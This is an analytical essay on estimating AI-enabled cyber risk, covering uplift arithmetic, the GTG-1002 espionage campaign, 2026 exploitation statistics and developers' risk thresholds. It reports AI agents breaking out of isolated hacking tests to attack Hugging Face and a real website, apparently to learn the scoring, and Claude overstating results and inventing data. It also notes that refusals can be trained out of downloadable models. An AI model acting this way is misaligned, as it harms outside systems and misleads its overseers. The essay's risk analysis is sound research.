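In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated losses at the 2025 level were below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. But skilled attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them, so a lasting fall seems unlikely. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a flaw in the method. The language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which excluded the largest losses and lowered the average.

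Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies the factors, the humans' estimates of the total increase could be more than ten times larger than the simulated ones.

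The human experts also disagreed. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware groups. Others said the main barrier was never technical, since suppliers choose whom to work with (LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin) and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. Hacking benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure whether a group can find suppliers or get victims to pay.

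The final step, getting paid, had the lowest chance of success in the table and therefore the most room to improve. It also had the weakest link to the benchmarks, because skill at finding software flaws may not make anyone a better negotiator. If AI made all nine technical steps certain to succeed but did not improve the chance of getting paid, 30% of attempts would end in payment, which is still about 16 times the baseline rate.

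Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The uncertainty grew with the level of AI capability, and the human experts in particular thought extreme losses more plausible at the saturated level. That level was hypothetical in 2025 but is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026, so the estimates that matter most now are also the least certain. Most of the figures also come from a language model's guesses about other language models. The direction of the results is believable for most scenarios, though their size is still too uncertain to rely on.

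The method is more useful than the figures because it shows where people disagree. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same tool that SaferAI used, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on those that feed into it. An assessor can add new evidence, such as a test result or an incident report, to the quantity it bears on and recalculate the rest.

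### Defenders have the model too

Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of the nine scenarios because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they accept that future versions should include these responses. The omission probably matters little for a small firm with no security staff, but more for the makers of widely used software, who can look for their own flaws. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that by 2024 had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in such software.

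Defenders' uplift is how much a model improves defence over the tools defenders already have. It lowers the same probabilities that attackers' uplift raises. In the invented chain, if defenders used the new model to cut the share of intrusions that go undetected from 25% to about 8%, the attackers' success rate would fall from 6% back to 2%. The harm would then be roughly the same as before the model, even though both sides had gained a lot from it.

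The two effects rarely happen at the same time. An attacker can use a flaw on the day the model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and persuade customers to install it. Attackers can also study the repair to learn what the flaw was. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 British government report which found that criminals often had a working exploit within a week of a repair's release, and that a tenth of devices might still lack the repair four months later.

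Suppose the criminals in the invented chain make 100 attempts a month. Without the model, 2% of attempts pay, which gives 24 payments a year. Now suppose the developer releases the model to everyone at once. Attackers need a month to adopt it, after which 6% of their attempts pay. Defenders need six months to find and repair their flaws with it, after which access falls to 15% and 1.5% of attempts pay. The year's total is 41 payments, with 2 in the first month, 30 in the next five months and 9 in the last six.

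If the developer instead gives defenders the model six months before anyone else, attackers collect 12 payments in the first half of the year and 9 in the second. The total of 21 is lower than if the model had never existed. The model has the same capability in both cases, and it gives an attacker the same help against an unrepaired system.

The figures favour early access for defenders because they are based on repairs that work well. If the repairs reduced the share of attempts that gain access only to 30%, 3% of attempts would still end in payment. There would then be 50 payments with immediate release and 30 with the delay, so the delay would still help, but the model would do net harm either way. The delay would also achieve less if a rival released a similar model in the meantime, or if the firms most at risk did not have early access.

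### Safeguards and the form of release

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything a model is able to do, because determined people still find ways around safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The multiplication should apply only to the harm that the model adds, since attackers who fail to get access still have their old methods. If R₀ is the yearly loss without the model, R₁ the loss if every attacker could use it freely, and g the share who manage to, then roughly

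R = R₀ + g(R₁ − R₀).

With 20 payments a year before the model and 60 with free use of it, safeguards that stop three-quarters of attackers would leave 30.

The value of g depends on the attacker, so a single figure can mislead. Safeguards might stop 95% of casual users but only 10% of professionals, who may cause most of the damage. In the test of 2024 chatbots, the models refused 19% to 36% of the questions that stated a malicious purpose but at most 10% of the neutral versions, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals alone could not prevent that kind of misuse. An administrator and an intruder may need the same answer, so refusing both would also reduce the defenders' uplift.

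The form of release matters as much as the safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and strengthen its filters after an incident, so g can fall over time. When anyone can download the weights, people can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot see what they do, so g is close to 1 for anyone with the skill and equipment to run the model. It will stay there because nobody can recall the copies. A verdict on the risk of such a release therefore has to cover the years people will go on using the model, including any improvements they make to it.

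## What recorded attacks show about harm

Researchers can use recorded attacks to check some of the guesses that Murray and colleagues had to make, because these attacks involve real attackers, defences and victims. But an attack is recorded only if someone notices it and publishes an account. Such accounts rarely establish what the attackers could have done without AI or what the victims lost.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

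In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its agent program, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it traced the operation, closed the accounts it found and notified the affected organisations.

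Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, testing flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, a database theft, the model worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to 20 minutes.

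The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If "a handful" means five, the group breached about 17% of its targets, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%. This is the success rate of a skilled group using Claude. It does not measure uplift, because Anthropic had no matching set of targets that the same group attacked without Claude.

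### What the critics disputed

Within days, some critics questioned how autonomous the model had been, others whether the attack was new, and others whether it had done much damage.

The doubts about autonomy concern absolute capability. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that organised Claude's work, and that building it was the hardest part. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber security agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was.

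Most of this is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, which covers the work done once the framework existed. Suppose the campaign took 1,000 hours of work, of which Claude did 850, but people had already spent 500 hours building the framework. Claude's share of the whole project would then be 57% instead of 85%. The objection is stronger against Anthropic's claim that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention". Klein himself told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic.

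The doubts about novelty are about uplift. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the tools, saying that the framework integrated existing ones rather than creating new capabilities. Easterly asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

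Klein answered that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This fits the estimate of Claude's share, since if the model does 80 to 90% of a ten-person job, one or two people can do the rest. That would be a large gain in throughput, even with no new technique. But Klein compared Claude with human labour, whereas Easterly asked about a baseline that includes ordinary automation. Nobody has published a comparison with that baseline.

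Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude had given the attackers speed and scale, but asked whether that was enough to make hackers put up with Claude's limitations. She also found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American product whose maker could monitor its use, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign was partly a demonstration and is a poor guide to how often such groups will use AI when they want to stay hidden.

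Less is known about the damage. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had extracted a large amount of private data and had probably passed their access on to other teams, but it named no victims and estimated no losses. In The Stack, a security specialist known as djnn asked what information the attackers had taken and who was at risk. Another specialist, Daniel Card, pointed out that attackers already wreck poorly maintained organisations with simple scripts. A better attacker may do those organisations little extra harm. His point applies less to well-defended targets, and GTG-1002 may have attacked some.

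Beaumont and djnn also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Klein said Anthropic had shared them privately. Without public indicators, outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, which lowers confidence in all its claims about the campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models. A possible motive is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but it isn't evidence that the account is false, and Anthropic was admitting that its own product had helped spies.

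The campaign is fairly good evidence that a skilled group can save a lot of labour with an agent, but weak evidence about harm, because the only measure of harm is an imprecise count of intrusions.

### Google's case of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had planned to use it in a mass attack. The flaw was in a popular system administration tool and let someone with a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication. Google alerted the tool's maker, which released a fix, and said this "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use.

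Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, though it did not believe the model was its own Gemini. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google's other reason was that the flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. That suggests uplift over a scanner, but skilled people also find such flaws, and Google did not estimate how long these criminals would have needed without AI.

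The exploit caused no recorded harm, so loss statistics would count this case as zero, although the expected loss before Google intervened was higher. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass attacks, because extortion makes it hard to keep exploiting one for long. The exploit required passwords, which would have limited the damage. If the criminals had held working passwords for 500 of 10,000 installations, they could have broken into at most 500, however good the exploit was.

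Google might have missed the AI's role if the criminals had cleaned up the code. The Stack describes an earlier case in which the security firm Volexity concluded that a suspected Chinese group had used language models. Volexity based this on the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Public cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers, and the first case Google identified may not have been the first to occur.

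### Attack figures for 2026

Google's threat researchers tracked disclosed and exploited flaws from January 2025 to August 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, published a count for the first half of 2026, which Joos (2026) summarises.

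| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August) | Google |
| Flaws exploited per month | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August) | Google |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August) | Google |
| High-risk flaws exploited | 28 (all of 2025) | 75 (January to August) | Google |
| Median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation | 120 days (a year earlier) | 80 days (first half) | VulnCheck |

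Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. Google recorded 141 in eight months, while VulnCheck logged 495 in six. Changes in one source's count are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two.

The rise in exploited flaws looks real. At the 2025 rate, Google would have recorded about 85 by August instead of 141, a gap too large to be chance if the flaws were independent. But they may not be, because a single campaign can exploit several flaws. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that such small counts are sensitive to campaigns and to software makers' disclosure schedules. The rise in zero-days is less certain, since August alone had 22 and the other seven months averaged about nine, barely above the 2025 figure.

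It is much harder to show that AI caused any of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) claims that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence for discovery is direct, because researchers can credit AI with finding particular flaws, although Google thinks public data undercounts them. For exploitation, Google's researchers called it only "possible" that attackers were using AI to turn published fixes and flaw descriptions into working exploits faster. By August, attackers also had about twice as many new flaws to choose from each month as in January, which could increase exploitation even if attackers weren't using AI.

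The larger supply of new flaws could also explain some of the fall in the median time. Suppose that, for every 5,000 flaws disclosed, attackers start exploiting ten within a month and another ten about six months later. While disclosures are steady, half of each month's newly exploited flaws are recent. If disclosures double, attackers will start exploiting 20 recent flaws and ten older ones each month until the larger batches reach six months old. The median time from disclosure to exploitation falls, even though no attacker is working faster.

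Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. That is 1.3%, roughly the same as the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. It is also likely to rise, because half of the flaws that attackers exploit are first exploited more than 80 days after disclosure, and many of the 1,061 had probably been disclosed more recently than that.

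The figure does not measure attacks that use AI. An attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found, or exploit an AI-found flaw without using AI. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week. AI contributed to that harm by finding the flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

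All these figures count flaws, not victims or money. Attackers might use one flaw against a single ministry and another against thousands of small firms. Even if AI had caused the entire rise in exploitation, the figures would not show how much it had added to losses, so the average damage in Murray and colleagues' formula would still be a guess.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters reporter Vicens in May 2026 that most threats still did not rely on AI and that ransomware attacks were already happening in under an hour. This was a practitioner's judgement and may already be out of date. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers increasingly using autonomous frameworks with several agents.

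### The argument that no catastrophe followed

The Next Web makes the case for calm. In July 2026, Oracle repaired 1,449 flaws in its regular update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft repaired a record 622. Attackers had capable models and a flood of newly published flaws, yet the predicted wave of attacks had not come. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". Written out in full, the argument is:

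1. Developers have released models that are very good at hacking.
2. If these models greatly increased operational risk, a catastrophe or a surge in attacks would have followed by now.
3. Neither has followed.
4. So the models do not greatly increase operational risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise depends on at least five assumptions:

- Delay. Attackers must have had time to adopt the models. Klein described criminals copying text from chatbots in March 2025, and a state group running an agent framework that September. Adoption can therefore take months, and the harm may come later still if spies save their access for a crisis.
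- Detection. Someone must notice the attacks and recognise AI's part in them. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's own service instead of a downloaded model.
- Safeguards. The quiet must not be due to refusals, monitoring and closed accounts. In both cases above, a company stepped in, and without that the harm might have been greater.
- Restricted access. Attackers must actually have the models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so an absence of attacks using it says little about what would follow a general release. Vicens reports that its computing demands also limited who could use it, but that people in the industry expected this barrier to fall.
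- Patching. Defenders must not have prevented the harm by repairing flaws first. The large July updates suggest that some of them were doing so.

If safeguards, restricted access or patching explains the quiet, it would be a mistake to cite the quiet as a reason to abandon them.

Some arithmetic shows how much weight the argument can bear. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

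e^(−λt).

This chance falls below 5% once λ exceeds about 3/t. Six months without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates above about six a year, at the usual 5% level. Few people who worry about AI predict a rate close to that.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that capable models lead to one catastrophe a year or one every ten years. Six months without a catastrophe have a 61% chance at the first rate and a 95% chance at the second, so they should modestly lower the probability of the first rate, from 50% to 39%. If people would recognise only half of such catastrophes as involving AI, six months without a recognised one should lower it only to 44%.

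The record is strong evidence against a large, immediate rise in newly exploited flaws. If AI had quickly raised the number tenfold, Google would have recorded about 850 by August, and it could hardly have missed them. The record doesn't rule out more victims per flaw, and it is only weak evidence against rare disasters.

Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam gave ITPro two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either models can't yet find many important ones, or states and brokers are using them unnoticed. He thought the second less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. OpenAI's claim that its researchers had found 588 previously unknown exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel now makes the first explanation harder to accept. A third possibility is that attackers don't need many zero-days while so many known flaws remain unpatched, which would fit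 Google's finding that most of the growth came from flaws already public.

People who fear these models should not use the five assumptions to explain away every year with few attacks, because each assumption leads to predictions that can be checked. If delay is the reason, attacks should increase as the models age. If safeguards are the reason, misuse should shift towards downloadable models without them. If neither happens over several years, there will be much stronger grounds for calm than there were in 2026.

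### Harm with no malicious user

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that was supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The damage included at least the breach itself, and OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

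OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents on 4 August. In the first, AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a cyber-range test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. In the second, a configuration error left a test run by Irregular connected to the internet, and the model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

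Marginal uplift can't describe these cases because it measures how much a model helps an attacker who wants to succeed, and nobody here wanted the victims attacked. A model that adds little for criminals who already have similar tools could still attack someone during a test. The usual reassurance that attackers could do the same without the model doesn't apply when there would have been no attack without it.

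A risk estimate therefore needs a second term. Let T be the number of runs a year in which an agent has hacking tools and some possible route to the outside world, q the chance that a run harms an outside system, and D′ the average damage when that happens. Then

R = (N × A × P × D) + (T × q × D′).

If one test run in 10,000 led to an incident, 50,000 runs a year would lead to an average of five incidents with no criminal involved. That rate depends on how well testers isolate the agent, how readily it goes beyond its instructions, and how capable it is of breaking into real systems. A gain in absolute capability can therefore raise this risk even if it gives criminals no uplift.

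OpenAI points out that both incidents in its August disclosure happened in tests with some safeguards reduced, conditions that do not reflect ordinary use. That is a good reason not to apply the same q to customers' use of the released models. But testers need those conditions to measure what a model can do, and they often test before release. Keeping a dangerous model from the public reduces the harm that criminals can do with it, but not the harm it might do during its developer's tests.

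## Which question each developer's risk threshold asks

A developer has to decide how to handle a new model before there is any record of attacks made with it, so its safety framework sets thresholds that require certain safeguards for models with certain abilities. The wording of a threshold determines whether a verdict such as "High" is a claim about absolute capability, marginal uplift or operational risk. Some thresholds combine two of these, but the tests behind the verdicts mostly measure only absolute capability.

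### OpenAI's wording

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks an area of capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

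These criteria concern operational risk, but they cover how bad the harm could be and not how often it would happen. They apply to hacking as a whole, so once OpenAI had decided that AI hacking could cause severe harm of a new kind, individual models did not have to meet the "net new" criterion.

One of the two thresholds for individual models is High, which a model reaches in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition lists two ways to do this: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Removing bottlenecks is a standard of uplift, specifically in the volume of operations, because it depends on what holds attackers back now. The two examples are standards of absolute capability, because a tester can check whether a model automates an operation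 without knowing anything about attackers.

A model can meet one half of the threshold without meeting the other. Suppose a model triples the output of a skilled criminal team, but a team member has to correct it at every step. It removes a bottleneck but automates very little. Now suppose a second model can attack moderately protected companies from start to finish by itself, but a free model released a month earlier can do the same. The second model automates the whole attack, but the free model had already removed the bottleneck.

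The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the first case as a worry, because High requires "automating" and AI might greatly boost human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI would probably apply the threshold this way, but the text is looser. It says "including by automating", which leaves room for other ways of removing a bottleneck. A developer that tests only what a model does alone would still be likely to miss those other ways.

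OpenAI's biological threshold specifies an attacker (a novice) and a baseline (the tools available in 2021), but its cyber threshold specifies neither. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model counts as High, because one is thinking of a beginner and the other of a ransomware gang.

The Critical threshold is almost entirely a standard of absolute capability, since neither way of reaching it depends on what attackers already have. A model can reach it by finding zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turning them into working exploits without human guidance, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

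OpenAI's reasons for the two levels do involve a comparison with existing risks. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors", while Critical ones create a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent. But OpenAI uses this comparison to justify the thresholds, and testers don't repeat it for each model.

### The same thresholds in a legal document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets out similar levels as tiers. It defines Tier 2 for cyber offence as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", achieved by removing the same bottlenecks in the same two ways as High. Unlike the cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, this definition specifies a type of attacker and uses the word "uplift", but it still gives no baseline or amount. Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly.

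Tier 1 covers both a model whose help is equivalent to public resources and one that gives "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. The first has about zero uplift over a search engine, while the second could save a working criminal a lot of time. Readers cannot tell from a "Tier 1" verdict which description applies.

The two documents also define harm differently. The legal one covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. An attack that cost companies $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under that definition, but would fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently, which is reasonable for documents with different purposes. But when OpenAI judges the risk of severe harm to be sufficiently small, readers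 need to know which definition it is using.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, combined uplift and harm, so a model reached the cyber level if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and reserved its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable one. That is a demanding standard of uplift, since a model cannot uniquely enable what another tool already makes possible. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold but listed cyber operations among the capabilities the company would keep investigating.

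A single model could get three different verdicts under these rules, even if each developer applied its own correctly. Suppose the model can break into a well-protected corporate network unaided, and so can a rival's model that is already on sale. The first model would meet OpenAI's High threshold under its wording on automation. It would not meet Meta's highest level, because the rival's model offers another way to achieve the same outcome. Google DeepMind's verdict would depend on how much harm the model would add, which depends partly on whether the baseline includes the rival's model.

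The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that releases downloadable models, applies an explicit "marginal risk framework" to Beam, the company's first such model. Reflection aims to add no risk beyond what already exists. Its "Limited" rating for cyber offence means that, relative to comparable open models, the model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence and no material expansion of threats. "Critical" means that the model contributes decisively to serious harm that would not have been possible with an open model already released, or with a leading closed model that lacks robust safeguards. This standard measures uplift over the latest AI, so it is exposed to baseline drift. A contribution that is material but not decisive would fall between the two definitions.

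Developers also revise these texts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. Anyone quoting a threshold should therefore give its date.

### How little the wording pins down

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

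Each company's score depends on the judgement of reviewers, who checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A low score also doesn't mean that a company is careless, since its practice may be better than its document. But the finding about vague words is easy to confirm from the thresholds quoted above, because neither "substantial capability uplift" nor "no material shift" comes with a number.

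Suppose a trial found that a model raised novices' success on a set of attacks from 10% to 25%. One company could call the 15-point increase material because success had more than doubled, and another could call it immaterial because three-quarters of the novices still failed. Neither would be breaking its own rule. A threshold of "at least 20 points over web search, for people without security training" might be set at the wrong level, but everyone could see whether a model had crossed it.

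Vague wording has some justification, because nobody knows how many points of uplift correspond to how much harm. A precise number could give false confidence, and it might push a developer to design tests whose results fall just under it. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. But vague wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word, which matters more now that laws refer to these documents. A provisional number that the developer had to revise in public would address much of the objection to precise numbers.

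### What the tests measure

The table compares the operative words of four thresholds with the main evidence behind a recent verdict. The biological threshold, whose wording is the most explicit about uplift, is included for contrast.

| Threshold | Operative words | Question | Main evidence | Recent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling" | Uplift in volume, with examples of capability | Hacking challenges and a benchmark of known flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: High |
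| OpenAI, cyber Critical | zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Absolute capability | Exploit benchmarks and expert-led tests | GPT-6 Astra: reached |
| OpenAI, biological High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift over the tools of 2021 | Mostly question-and-answer tests, with some earlier laboratory trials | GPT-6 Astra: treated as High |
| Reflection, cyber Limited | "no material shift" in the balance between attack and defence | Uplift over open models, and harm | 50 hacking challenges | Beam: Limited |

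The evidence fits the question best for Critical, because both concern what the model can do alone. For cyber High, OpenAI used its own capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known flaws. These show whether a model can solve a problem, but a reader still has to infer that real attackers were stuck on such problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired both tests because the best models have saturated them. A saturated test cannot show that a new model is below High, so the lower boundary of High now depends on other evidence.

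### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI based its verdict on Astra on automated benchmarks and on attacks directed by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the browser engine. That score is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for "Critical" than it looks.

The benchmark supplies the flaws, while the threshold requires a model to find unknown ones. The score also counts the best of five attempts at each flaw. If a model succeeded with probability p on every try, and the tries were independent, it would solve all 41 flaws at least once with probability

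(1 − (1 − p)⁵)⁴¹.

This is about one half when p is 56%, so a model that failed nearly half of its individual attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score. Finally, OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. On one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that.

OpenAI responded by building a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. According to OpenAI, Astra also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during separate expert-led assessments, and turned them into complete working attacks.

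The expert-led results support the verdict best because they match the threshold's wording most closely. But they cover few systems, and the threshold refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI had to generalise from a browser and an operating system to critical systems in general. That step is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended programs in ordinary use, and AISI's later result on Zero Energy is consistent with it. But a bank's payment system or a power station's controls may be hard to attack for different reasons, such as secrecy about how they work.

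None of this evidence measures uplift, meaning how much better a skilled team would do with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, or than with its own experts and a few more weeks. OpenAI did not need to know that to apply its threshold, but a reader who takes "Critical" to mean "gives attackers a large new advantage" is assuming an uplift that the evidence does not show.

### Beam and "necessary but not sufficient"

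Reflection tested Beam on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular. Forty tested single skills and ten were long, multi-stage scenarios. The model worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, roughly half of the 21 medium ones and only a few of the 14 hard ones, and it failed the single expert one. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50.

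Reflection calls strong performance on such challenges "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". It is right that this evidence is not sufficient, because the challenges involve no human attacker and so cannot measure how much a model would help one.

It is doubtful that a high score is necessary for uplift, because a model can help a person without being able to finish the job. A low score is therefore weak grounds for concluding that a model gives no uplift, and for clearing it on challenge results alone. OpenAI relied on much the same inference when it rated o1-preview "Low" in 2024. A low score does support the narrower conclusion that a novice is unlikely to be able to hand over a whole attack to the model.

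Reflection's reasoning about Beam can be reconstructed in three steps.

1. If Beam gave attackers much more than comparable open models do, it would score well above them on these challenges.
2. Beam outscored the other Western open models but fell short of the leading open ones.
3. So Beam gives attackers little that they could not already get.

This is a better use of challenge scores than reading an absolute score as a measure of uplift, because every model faces the same challenges and the question is only which model does better. It also suits a downloadable model, because an attacker can obtain its rivals too. The first step remains an assumption, since Beam might be better at some skill the challenges don't cover, or cheaper to run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing than many models of its class, which could matter to an attacker with thousands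 of targets.

Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam failed five of them but solved the second-highest number of hard ones, which suggests that its failures were not simply due to a lack of skill. Reflection did not tune its agent program for hacking and accepts that a stronger one could raise the score materially. Refusals may also have lowered the score, because Beam's training includes refusing cyber requests and only the correct flag earned credit. Anyone who downloads a model can replace the agent program and train away the refusals, so the relevant score is the one Beam would get with a stronger agent program and no refusals. That score could well be higher, though probably not by enough to put Beam far beyond the best open models.

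Reflection also cites the "limited marginal uplift over tools already available" as a reason for the Limited rating, alongside the benefits of open release to defenders. But the rating is mostly supposed to establish that uplift is limited. For biological weapons, Reflection did try to measure uplift. It gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, a rival open model, and had both groups plan a dangerous task. Reflection acknowledges that twenty people are too few to settle much. A similar trial with hacking tasks, and a third group using only web search, would have tested the claim about uplift more directly than another 50 challenges.

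### Who has to prove what

Tests rarely show beyond doubt which side of a threshold a model is on, so the verdict depends heavily on what the developer does when the evidence is inconclusive. The phrases developers usually use differ mainly in this respect.

| Phrase | Example | What the developer asserts | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not reached" | Astra, AI self-improvement, September 2026 | The model lacks the capability | The developer should not use the phrase |
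| "Treated as High" | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High safeguards will apply | Safeguards apply |
| "Cannot rule out" | Astra, 7 August 2026 | Tests have not excluded the capability | Safeguards apply while testing continues |
| "Reached" | Astra, September 2026 | The model has the capability | The developer should not use the phrase |

The arithmetic of precaution explains the two middle rows. Let p be the probability that a model is really over the threshold, c the cost of applying the stronger safeguards, and L the loss if the model is over the threshold and the developer does not apply them. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth applying when pL is greater than c, or

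p > c/L.

If leaving out needed safeguards would be 50 times as bad as applying them, the developer should apply them whenever p, the probability that the model is above the threshold, exceeds 2%. A developer can therefore reach a precautionary verdict while thinking that the model is probably below the threshold. A headline that changes "cannot rule out" to "probably is" overstates the verdict.

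### "Not reached"

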